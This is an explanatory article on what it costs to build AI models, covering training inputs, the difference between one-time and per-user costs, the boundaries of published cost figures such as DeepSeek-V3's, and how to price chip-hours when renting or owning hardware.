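# What it takes to build an AI system: inputs, costs and calendar time

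## The inputs to an AI system and the two kinds of cost

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators have one or more models at their core, with ordinary software around them. Building a model takes data, specialised chips, software, skilled staff and a good deal of calendar time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Smaller models cost far less. Budgeting for a model, or judging someone else's budget, requires a list of the inputs and a way to separate one-time costs from those that recur with every user.

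### How developers make and run a model

Language models, the kind behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. They start at random values. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program compares that prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

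Developers call this first, long stage pre-training. It produces a base model, which a textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes as generally not yet fit for practical use. Developers then make the model useful through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, or have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference.

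*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six openly released models. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training, then about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material in an intermediate stage (mid-training), and then 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. These counts understate the human labour in the later stages. Bengio and colleagues describe pre-training as requiring a lot of data and computation, and post-training as requiring only moderate computation but a lot of labour.

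The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Pre-training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on another open family of models, uses this approximation to compare systems. An invented project that trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × 30 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

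A single chip would take too long to do that work, so developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which perform many calculations at once. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a real project of almost the same size as the invented one, with 32 billion parameters and about 6 trillion tokens. The project used a cluster of 1,024 chips for about 56 days, or roughly 150 years of work for one chip.

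### Eight resources

Computation gets the most attention, but it is one of eight inputs that Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) list in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*. They objected that researchers measured progress by performance alone, such as a game score or an error rate, and left out the resources used to achieve it. The table pairs each input with an example from *K2-Horizon*.

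| Resource | What it covers | Example from *K2-Horizon* |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Text, images, measurements and other material to learn from | A pre-training collection of 22 trillion tokens |
| Knowledge | Rules, constraints and assumptions that people supply | A rule that ties the size of each parameter adjustment to the size of the model |
| Software | The main algorithm, its libraries, the operating system | xLLM, the team's own training framework |
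| Hardware | Computers, sensors, motors, batteries | Servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each |
| Manipulation | Human work on the system, such as correction and supervision | Engineers who rewind a failing training run |
| Computation | Use of the processors | About 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train the 32-billion-parameter model, by the rule of six |
| Network | Communication between machines | A link of 400 gigabits per second for every chip |
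| Time | Calendar time, including waiting and repeated cycles | 13.3 days of post-training for the largest model |

The K2 Team's account shows why human labour, or "manipulation", deserves its own line. A monitoring program restarts the run from a saved copy whenever the training error jumps. At one point in the pre-training of the largest model, it restarted from the same copy more than forty times, and the run got past the trouble only after a rewind to an earlier copy. The team had deliberately let the program keep retrying from the same copy, because repeated failure at one spot signals that an engineer should step in and decide how far back to go.

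Budgets also tend to leave out calendar time. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, a later revision of the 2018 paper, gives the example of a digital assistant that needs weeks of data before weekly patterns appear. Extra staff cannot shorten that wait, though simulation or old data sometimes can. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is called the critical path, and its length sets the shortest possible schedule.

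The boundaries between the eight inputs are fuzzy, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concede. They would count labelled examples as data and the hours spent teaching a robot as manipulation, although people do the work in both cases. Current practice has blurred the lines further. About 10 trillion of the tokens that the K2 Team prepared for pre-training are synthetic, meaning that computer programs produced them, so a good part of the data is the product of earlier computation. The team's rule for parameter adjustments came from small trial runs, so it is knowledge gained through computation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues see no harm in such overlap as long as the list covers every resource, but a budget must also count each resource only once. The later revision adds load (the size of the model in memory) and energy to the list. Energy is especially easy to count twice, since the rental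 price of a chip usually includes its electricity.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one lets a developer use less of the other, and complements when each is of little use without the other. Synthetic text can replace some human-written text, so the two are substitutes, at least over some range. Chips and network links are complements, because a thousand chips can train one model only if they exchange results constantly, and with slow links many would sit idle.

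Two inputs can be both substitutes and complements, as Miles Brundage described for hardware and software in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015). A more efficient algorithm can substitute for a faster machine, since either gives faster results when the other input is fixed. But software that splits a task across many machines makes it worthwhile to buy more hardware, so the two also raise each other's value. Brundage added that more hardware indirectly speeds up the search for better algorithms, because researchers can run more experiments in a given time. A manager who saves money on chips may therefore slow down the research.

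Economists use a formula called a production function to relate the quantities of inputs to the quantity of output. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies this idea to AI, with computing resources and developers' time as inputs and new models as output. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is near 0 when the inputs can hardly replace each other and above 1 when they can do so easily.

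### System cost and application cost

A list of inputs does not yet show how often a developer pays for them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use speech recognition to make the point. Developers of some early systems trained them once and then spent hours adapting them to each of thousands of users. Later systems worked for a new speaker straight away. The first kind of expense is the system cost, which a developer pays once to conceive and produce the system. The second is the application cost, which comes again with each user or each new use. With a system cost C, and an application cost C_j for user number j, the total for n users is:

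total cost = C + (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

The average cost per user is C/n plus the average application cost. Suppose C is $20 million and every C_j is $2,000. For 100 users, the total is $20.2 million, or $202,000 each, nearly all of it system cost. For 10,000 users, the total is $40 million, or $4,000 each, half of it system cost and half application cost. With still more users, the average falls towards $2,000 but never below it.

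A developer can use this to judge when generality is worth buying. Suppose spending another $5 million once would make the system easier to adapt and halve the application cost to $1,000. Each user then saves $1,000, so the extra spending pays for itself at 5,000 users. At 10,000 users the total cost falls from $40 million to $35 million, but at 100 users it rises from $20.2 million to $25.1 million. The K2 Team made this kind of investment when it trained add-ons that speed up its models' text generation by as much as 2.2 times, since the training is a one-time expense and the models use the add-ons for every answer.

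The split between the two kinds of cost is less clean for today's models than for a speech recogniser on a desktop computer. Bengio and colleagues note that developers continue to fine-tune a model after release. This keeps the model current without repeating pre-training, but it means that development is only approximately a one-time cost. The application cost now depends on how people use the system as well as how many use it, so two customers with the same subscription can cost the provider very different amounts. Reasoning models, for example, need more computation for each question because they produce intermediate steps before they answer.

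Some of the costs of an AI system fall on people other than its developer. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of automated call centres, which saved companies money on staff but wasted customers' time and frustrated them. The application cost fell for the companies, but may well have risen for companies and customers combined.

### Comparing systems without a common price

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write the utility of an AI system as the benefit of its performance minus the cost of each resource. Comparing two systems this way requires a known price for every input and a known value for performance, and they argue that it often fails in practice because users value the inputs differently. For example, a large technology company may welcome a modest gain in speed that takes far more computation, while a start-up may have no use for it.

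They therefore compare systems using a Pareto surface, a concept from economics. A system is on the surface if no known alternative uses less of one input without performing worse or using more of another input. A system off the surface is dominated, meaning that another system does at least as well on every count and better on at least one. A buyer can rule out dominated systems without knowing any prices, but the choice among the remaining systems depends on the buyer.

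Their first case study was the AlphaGo family, programs by the laboratory DeepMind that play the board game Go. They compared the versions on three dimensions: playing strength, computation, and reliance on human play. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the front. AlphaGo Fan was not on it because AlphaGo Zero was stronger, took less computation and learned without human games. AlphaZero, which many regarded as the breakthrough, was not on it either. It played chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, but none of the three dimensions measured this generality.

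The result was also fragile. A Pareto comparison can be made without prices, but it requires complete quantities. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* puts AlphaGo Master on the Pareto front in place of AlphaGo Lee, and notes that its figures leave out the computation for self-play games because some of the original papers were unclear about it.

If a user picks program A or program B at random for each match, average performance lies halfway between them, but the cost includes building both. On a chart of performance against development cost, the Pareto front therefore runs in steps rather than in a straight line from A to B.

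A comparison of two K2 models has no overall winner. One has 32 billion parameters and the other 36 billion, and both were trained on the same text. The 36-billion model activates only about a seventh as many parameters for each token, so it needs about a seventh of the computation, but it takes slightly more memory. At the end of pre-training, it trailed by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests. An operator who pays by the FLOP would choose the 36-billion model, while an operator whose machine barely holds 32 billion parameters would choose the smaller one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* has a frontier chart that plots test performance against pre-training FLOP alone, so it could not show this difference in memory, or any difference in data, staff or time.

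### What developers report

Such comparisons are only as reliable as the published record, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also checked. They reviewed papers on five versions of AlphaGo and its successors and on 20 entries for systems that learn to play Atari video games, a common test at the time. For each resource, they noted whether the paper reported it fully or in part, left it out although it mattered, or had no need of it.

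Performance was fully covered for 23 of the 25 systems and partly covered for the other two, AlphaZero and one Atari system. Hardware was missing for all 25, and computation was only partly covered for most. Time was marked "not applicable" for every system.

Two of these results are questionable. To compare the Go programs, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues converted several types of processor into a common unit, so the papers must have included some information about the machines. Presumably that information was counted under computation, since the boundary between the categories is fuzzy. The mark for time is harder to accept. The reasoning may be that a program playing simulated games need not wait for events in the world. But the AlphaGo papers came out over two years, and the work behind them certainly took calendar time, a dimension that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues neglected here even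 though they criticize others for neglecting dimensions.

Commercial developers have not become much more open since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training computation were among the topics on which the companies disclosed least. Part of the drop may come from the new criteria and new companies in that year's index, but part of it comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation (6 × 10²³ FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025.

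The best figures on time come from open projects. Ettinger and colleagues chose to report elapsed days because they thought a single dollar figure, usually chip-hours multiplied by a market rate, poorly reflected the resources involved. Their project took 56 days, of which about 47 went to pre-training and the other stages of the base model, and about 9 to post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $2.75 million. The 56 days include restarts after crashes but not any substantial research on the recipe, which they warn could lengthen the schedule considerably. The K2 Team's timings similarly exclude the intervals between training stages, when staff prepared data, ran small comparison experiments or waited for a place on the cluster. Someone copying the K2 recipe would have to add those weeks to the reported time.

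## Deciding what a cost figure should cover

Two published costs for the same model can differ by a factor of ten or more and both be right. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4, the computation that produced the released model, cost $40 million, and that the hardware for that run cost $800 million to buy. The $40 million is an amortised cost, which counts only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, while the $800 million is the full price of machines that stayed useful long afterwards.

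An estimator therefore has to choose a boundary before pricing anything. The table runs from the narrowest common boundary to the widest.

| What the figure covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Rent for the chips during the final training run | What would it cost to repeat a known recipe? |
| The same, plus experiments and failed runs | How much computing power does a new model take to develop? |
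| The same, plus staff and data | What does the whole development project cost? |
| The same, but with the purchase price of the chips in place of rent | How much money does a company need to enter the industry? |
| The same, plus serving users | What does it cost to run an AI business? |

A developer either rents a chip or buys it, so a budget that includes both for the same chip counts it twice.

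### The $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3

The best-known cost figure with a narrow boundary is $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained the model, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active for each token), on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip used for one hour), and the later stages took another 124,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, although it used its own cluster.

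DeepSeek stated in its technical report that this figure covers the official training and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", as quoted in Interconnects' newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. An ablation is a trial run that changes or removes one part of the model or its training to see how much it matters. The figure also does not include the cost of staff or of acquiring data.

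The figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to the size of the model and its training data to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its dollar estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes cheaper computation.

Many readers nevertheless took the number to be the cost of building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. The blogger Simon Willison concluded that it was now possible to train such a model for less than $6 million, but this is true only for someone who already knows how to train it. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares the $5.6 million with $50–100 million for GPT-4 without showing that the two figures cover the same costs.

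Chip-hours allow a fairer comparison. Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, to train on a similar amount of text. The closest comparable dollar figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's to train", according to a remark by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that the research group Epoch AI quotes in its list of large models. DeepSeek's run looks small by either comparison, but much less so than when it is compared with a competitor's annual budget.

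Some critics of the number were also slightly wrong about what it covers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, compared it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. The comparison is apt, but they said the number covers only pre-training, when it also covers the later training stages.

Other published figures are narrower. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1 in the same column of a table. The MiniMax-M1 figure is labelled as the cost of one stage, three weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on 512 chips. A reader who misses the label could conclude that MiniMax-M1 cost about a tenth as much as DeepSeek-V3.

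### Adding experiments and failed runs

Interconnects guessed that pre-training experiments for DeepSeek-V3 took two to four times the computation that DeepSeek reported. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model, including the final run, took 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run alone. Logs from three open projects now provide measured multiples, two of which are above that range.

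The lowest figure comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, the main pre-training run took 276,480 chip-hours. More than a hundred ablations, a forced restart and some debugging took another 161,280, bringing the total to 1.6 times the main run. Hugging Face already had a working recipe from a smaller predecessor, and these counts leave out post-training.

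*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts 8.34 million chip-hours for the Olmo 3 family, 5.6 times the 1.49 million used in the final runs for all the released models. At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $16.7 million and the final runs to $3.0 million. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pre-training but more than 91% in every stage of post-training, where the final runs are short and the developers tried many variants. The total excludes 4.9 million hours of synthetic data generation, which the paper lists separately because they were run on a different kind of chip and are not comparable.

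Moshi, a model for spoken conversation by the French laboratory Kyutai, has the highest multiple. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs of 3,534 training runs. The final runs used less than 4% of about 3 million chip-hours, so the total was more than 25 times as large. Failed runs and debugging used almost 14%. Another 11% went to ablations and safety analyses, mostly after Kyutai had finished the model.

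Part of the gap between Moshi and the other projects arises because the counts start at different points. Kyutai was a new laboratory, so its logs go back to the first exploratory trials, while an established laboratory builds on earlier projects whose costs are not counted. There is no single right way to divide the cost of shared work. Epoch AI notes, for example, that the research behind GPT-5 probably informs GPT-6 as well, so OpenAI could reasonably charge it to either model or split it between them.

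Percentages also need care, because what they are a percentage of can change when a result is cited. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of the Olmo team's models, found that the impact of development was about 50% of that of training, or a third of the two combined. Morrison and colleagues later cite the same result as about 50% of total compute. To get the total from the final run, the first version implies multiplying by 1.5 and the second by 2.

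For the invented project with 30 billion parameters, these cases suggest a budget of $1.6 million to $5.6 million in computing power for every $1 million spent on the final run. A close copy of a documented recipe belongs near the bottom of that range, and a model with a newly designed post-training stage belongs near the top. A new kind of model, such as Moshi, could far exceed that range.

### Final training runs at three companies

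Commercial developers rarely publish such logs. But two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. This spending covers all the computation used to develop models: experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how much of the spending went to final runs and compares the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

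| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, the totals come from the filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They converted the number of operations used to train each released model to chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values to see how much the result varied. Since companies pay for a model's development some months before its release, they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. For instance, they matched MiniMax's spending up to September 2025 with its releases up to December.

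The error bars are wide, especially for MiniMax. One video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% figure is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not also remove the Hailuo experiments from the total.

The totals are also uncertain. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside providers, so the true total is higher and the share spent on final runs is lower. For OpenAI, Epoch AI elsewhere cites $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute in 2024, and a $4 billion total would raise the share from 9.6% to 12%. Final runs still appear to take a minority of the spending at all three companies, but the ranking of the companies by share may be wrong.

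Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because chips sit idle between jobs or while staff look for errors. Suppose a final run takes 20% of the chip-hours at 40% of the chips' peak speed, while experiments take the other 80% at 20% of peak speed. The final run then performs a third of all operations. Morrison and colleagues conclude instead that counting operations would make the share of development even larger, but this seems to be a mistake, because less efficient experiments perform fewer operations for the same money.

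### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work, while followers can read its papers, hire its staff or train on its models' outputs. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude as training material. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. If Hailuo were excluded, MiniMax might not fit either. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

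The share is a weak test in any case, because a follower that learns from others may cut spending on its final runs and its experiments by the same proportion. The share would then stay the same however much the follower saved.

The Moshi logs are more informative because they cover both standard and novel work within a single project. Total computation was about 6.5 times the final run for Moshi's text model, which followed a well-known design, and about 40 times for its new speech model. Kyutai also built a speech generator as a variant of the speech model, and the multiples for its two training phases were only about 9 and 12. The laboratory needed far fewer trials the second time, which supports the idea that a known method reduces the experiments needed, though this is only one project.

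Followers can also save through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this can cut the computation needed several-fold, though it acknowledges that the evidence is patchy. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to an existing smaller model. But smaller copies perform worse. On AIME, a mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and a copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

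Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Leading companies can copy followers too, and can keep their best models to themselves. Copying also takes time. A small academic team needed about seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. An estimator can budget for fewer experiments when a recipe is public, but should check that it is complete. DeepSeek, for example, published its methods in detail but not its training data.

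### Staff, data, hardware and users

Computing power is only part of the development cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, counting company shares as pay. They left out the cost of acquiring data, which they thought could be significant. More recently, Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

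DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists 139 technical authors. Interconnects guesses that a year of the company's operations cost close to $500 million, about 90 times the quoted training cost. The annual figure is too broad to use as the cost of V3 because it includes DeepSeek's other models and research.

For a company that wants to own its chips, the purchase price matters more than the rent. Interconnects uses a price of $30,000 per H100 chip, which puts 2,048 chips at $61 million, excluding servers and networks. That is 11 times the notional rent for V3. Patel and colleagues, in an outside estimate, put DeepSeek's total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion. That figure includes machines that DeepSeek uses for much besides training and shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of.

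Cottier and colleagues recommend using purchase cost to judge barriers to entry and financial risk, and amortised cost to judge the longer-term economics of training and deployment. A newcomer can avoid the upfront payment by renting hardware, but usually pays more for each run. In Cottier and colleagues' data, costs based on cloud rental prices were on average about twice the amortised costs.

Serving users is an application cost, so it can't be calculated from the training cost. Z.ai spent $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, about a twentieth of what it spent on R&D compute. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025.

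### A checklist for cost claims

- Which runs does the figure include: one training stage, a complete final run, or the runs for a whole family of models?
- Does it include experiments, failed runs and synthetic data? If so, when does the count start?
- Is it based on rent, amortised cost or purchase price, and what price per chip-hour does it assume?
- Are staff, data and serving in it?
- If it is a percentage, is the base the final run or the total, and is the unit dollars, chip-hours or operations?
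- Did the developer measure it, or did an outsider estimate it? How wide is the range?
- Does any figure next to it have the same boundary?

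## Pricing the computing power for a training run

Five numbers are enough to price a training run: the size of the model, the amount of text, the peak speed of the chips, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the hourly price of a chip. The calculation has three steps:

1. Operations = 6 × parameters × tokens
2. Chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)
3. Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

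The 6 in the formula reflects the roughly six operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating in FLOP per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes to useful work on the model. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips.

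The invented project, with 30 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, needs 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The usual reference chip for rental prices is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Its peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation:

1.08 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 758,000 chip-hours

At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs $1.9 million.

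### The price of a chip-hour

The $2.50 is within the range that Denain and Wu assumed for runs in 2024 and 2025, but prices have risen since. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October 2026. An index of actual deals with neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, was $2.74, and the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53. The invented run costs $2.1 million at the first price and $2.7 million at the second.

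*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the rental market, explains why such figures differ. Most rentals are privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, and providers often change their advertised prices only after contract prices have moved. The price of actual deals is therefore a better basis for an estimate, provided that chips are available at that price. In early 2026 they often were not. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had none left.

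Prices also change a lot over time, so a price is of little use in a budget without its date. In the history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the typical one-year contract for an H100 cost about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023, $1.70 by October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Short-term prices can change even faster. The H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 within a month on the trading platform Ornn, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report from September. There are also signs of falling prices, such as the glut described in The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

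The length of the contract also affects the cost. The hypothetical run needs the equivalent of 87 chips for a year, or 1,024 chips for about a month. A developer who rents 1,024 chips for a whole year at $2.35 per chip-hour owes $21 million, so the one-year rate saves money only if the developer has other work for the chips in the remaining eleven months.

The next table gives the cost of the invented run at different prices and levels of utilisation. The $2.00 column uses the price that DeepSeek and the Olmo 3 team assumed in their reports.

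| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $2.00 | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 758,000 | $1.5 million | $2.1 million | $2.7 million |
| 30% | 1,011,000 | $2.0 million | $2.8 million | $3.6 million |
| 20% | 1,517,000 | $3.0 million | $4.2 million | $5.4 million |

All of these values are plausible, but the highest result is 3.5 times the lowest. When someone prices several runs at once, the errors won't necessarily cancel out. Denain and Wu treated price and utilisation as conditions of the market or the period. In each simulated calculation, they drew one price and one utilisation value and applied them to every model, so values that made the estimate for one run too low made all the estimates too low.

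### Checking the method on real runs

The table compares the formula's result at 40% utilisation with the reported chip-hours for three models whose parameter and token counts are also public. All three developers used H100s or H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed.

| Model | Parameters × tokens | Formula at 40% | Reported | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
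| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 26.6 million | 30.8 million | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 37 billion (active) × 14.8 trillion | 2.31 million | 2.66 million | 35% |
| Olmo 3 32B, base model | 32 billion × about 6 trillion | 0.81 million | 1.16 million | 28% |

The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but the real runs took 15% to 43% longer than it predicts. Meta reported 38–43% utilisation while Llama was training, but the figure is 35% when measured against the total hours, presumably because the total includes time when chips were paid for but did no useful training. The gap is widest for Olmo 3, where the reported hours are 1,024 chips multiplied by 47 days. That count includes restarts, and it overstates the hours if part of the cluster was ever free for other work.

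The rule of six gives a slightly low estimate because it leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which is minor for short texts but grows with their length. DeepSeek-V3's 35% overstates the share of the chips' capacity that the run used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips have a higher peak speed.

A budget should use the utilisation implied by the total bill rather than the best rate a team measured. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pre-training on H800s, which have slower memory and connections than the H100. For the invented project, 30% is a sensible assumption. Pre-training then takes about 1 million chip-hours and costs $2.8 million at $2.74 per chip-hour.

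### Why reinforcement learning costs more per operation

Pre-training uses chips efficiently because a chip processes all the tokens of a text at once, so it can use each parameter many times after loading it from memory. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and it does so one token at a time. The chip must read the parameters again for each new token, and it spends much of the time waiting for data from memory. Generating many attempts in parallel helps, but some attempts are much longer than others, and chips that finish early may have to wait.

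Denain and Wu allow for this by assuming a lower utilisation, 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in the appendix. Suppose the invented project adds a stage of reinforcement learning with a tenth as many operations as pre-training. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the stage costs $0.4 million at 20% utilisation, $1.7 million at 5%, and $8.3 million, or three times as much as pre-training, at 1%.

The rule of six also needs a change here. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and the other four are needed only if the developer trains on that token. Developers often discard attempts, so an estimator should count the tokens the model writes separately from the tokens it trains on.

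If no such details are available, a similar project can serve as a guide. Post-training took 9 of the 56 days for Olmo 3, which added about a fifth to the time for the base model. Adding the same proportion would raise the cost of the invented project's final training run from $2.8 million to $3.3 million.

### From one run to R&D compute

Experiments and failed runs add to the cost of the final run. With the multiples of 1.6 and 5.6 from SmolLM3 and the Olmo 3 family, R&D compute for the invented project would cost between $5 million and $18 million. Both multiples are ratios of chip-hours, so they already account for the lower utilisation of experiments and need no further correction for it. A company that explores several designs at once may need more, since final runs account for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu compared.

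With a range this wide, it is not worth pricing the final run precisely. A developer can improve the estimate far more by working out how many experiments the team will run than by finding a better quote for an H100.

### Renting or owning the chips

An owner's bill for a training run is the amortised cost, meaning lost hardware value plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as fast as newer hardware gets cheaper, which leaves 72% of the price after one year. For runs much shorter than a year, they use an approximation that works out as follows:

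hourly cost of owning ≈ value per chip × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 + electricity

To get the full value per chip, Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip's price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by another 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Spheron, which rents out chips, found H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. At $30,000, the full value is about $60,500 per chip, and it falls by $2.23 an hour. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling together need another 700 watts per chip, and power costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $0.14 an hour.

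Owning costs a total of $2.37 an hour, only 14% less than renting at $2.74. With the most expensive cards, owning saves nothing. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the building, maintenance, data-centre staff and interest. Cottier and colleagues found a twofold gap between renting and owning, but they used public cloud prices, which large customers rarely pay.

At $2.37 per chip-hour to own and $2.74 to rent, owning is cheaper only if the chips are busy more than about 86% of the time, because an idle chip loses value just as fast as a busy one. Busy time is different from utilisation, since a chip can be busy all day at 30% of its peak speed. Renting suits a small team that trains one model a year. For the invented project, buying 1,024 chips with servers and network would cost $62 million, while the run itself costs about $3 million.

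The result depends heavily on how fast chips lose value, which nobody can know in advance. Judging by SemiAnalysis's prices for one-year contracts, the cost of renting an H100 fell by an average of 21% a year between early 2023 and October 2025, not far from what Cottier and colleagues assumed. By March 2026, rents had recovered enough to reduce the average decline since early 2023 to 9% a year. If resale values follow rents, a company that bought H100s in 2023 has done much better than it could have expected.

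For large buyers, the length of the commitment may matter more than the choice between renting and owning. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared data-centre contracts by their yearly price per megawatt of capacity. Contracts for three to six months cost about $40 million, and five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Building such a data centre cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years, so a buyer who signs for five years pays a price close to the owner's but also takes on much of the owner's risk. At SemiAnalysis's count of about 480 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips per megawatt, a chip-hour costs roughly $9.50 on a short contract and $2.30 to $4.40 on a five-year one.

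### How the cost of the largest runs has grown

Cottier and colleagues remain the main source on long-term growth in training costs. They estimated costs in three ways. The first gives the amortised cost, the second multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices, and the third covers a model's whole development, including experiments and research staff. They applied the first to 41 models, each among the ten largest by training computation at release, but had enough information to apply the third to only four.

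By the first method, the cost of these training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). The simpler method, using rental prices, gave almost the same growth, 2.5, so it is enough for an analyst who only wants the trend.

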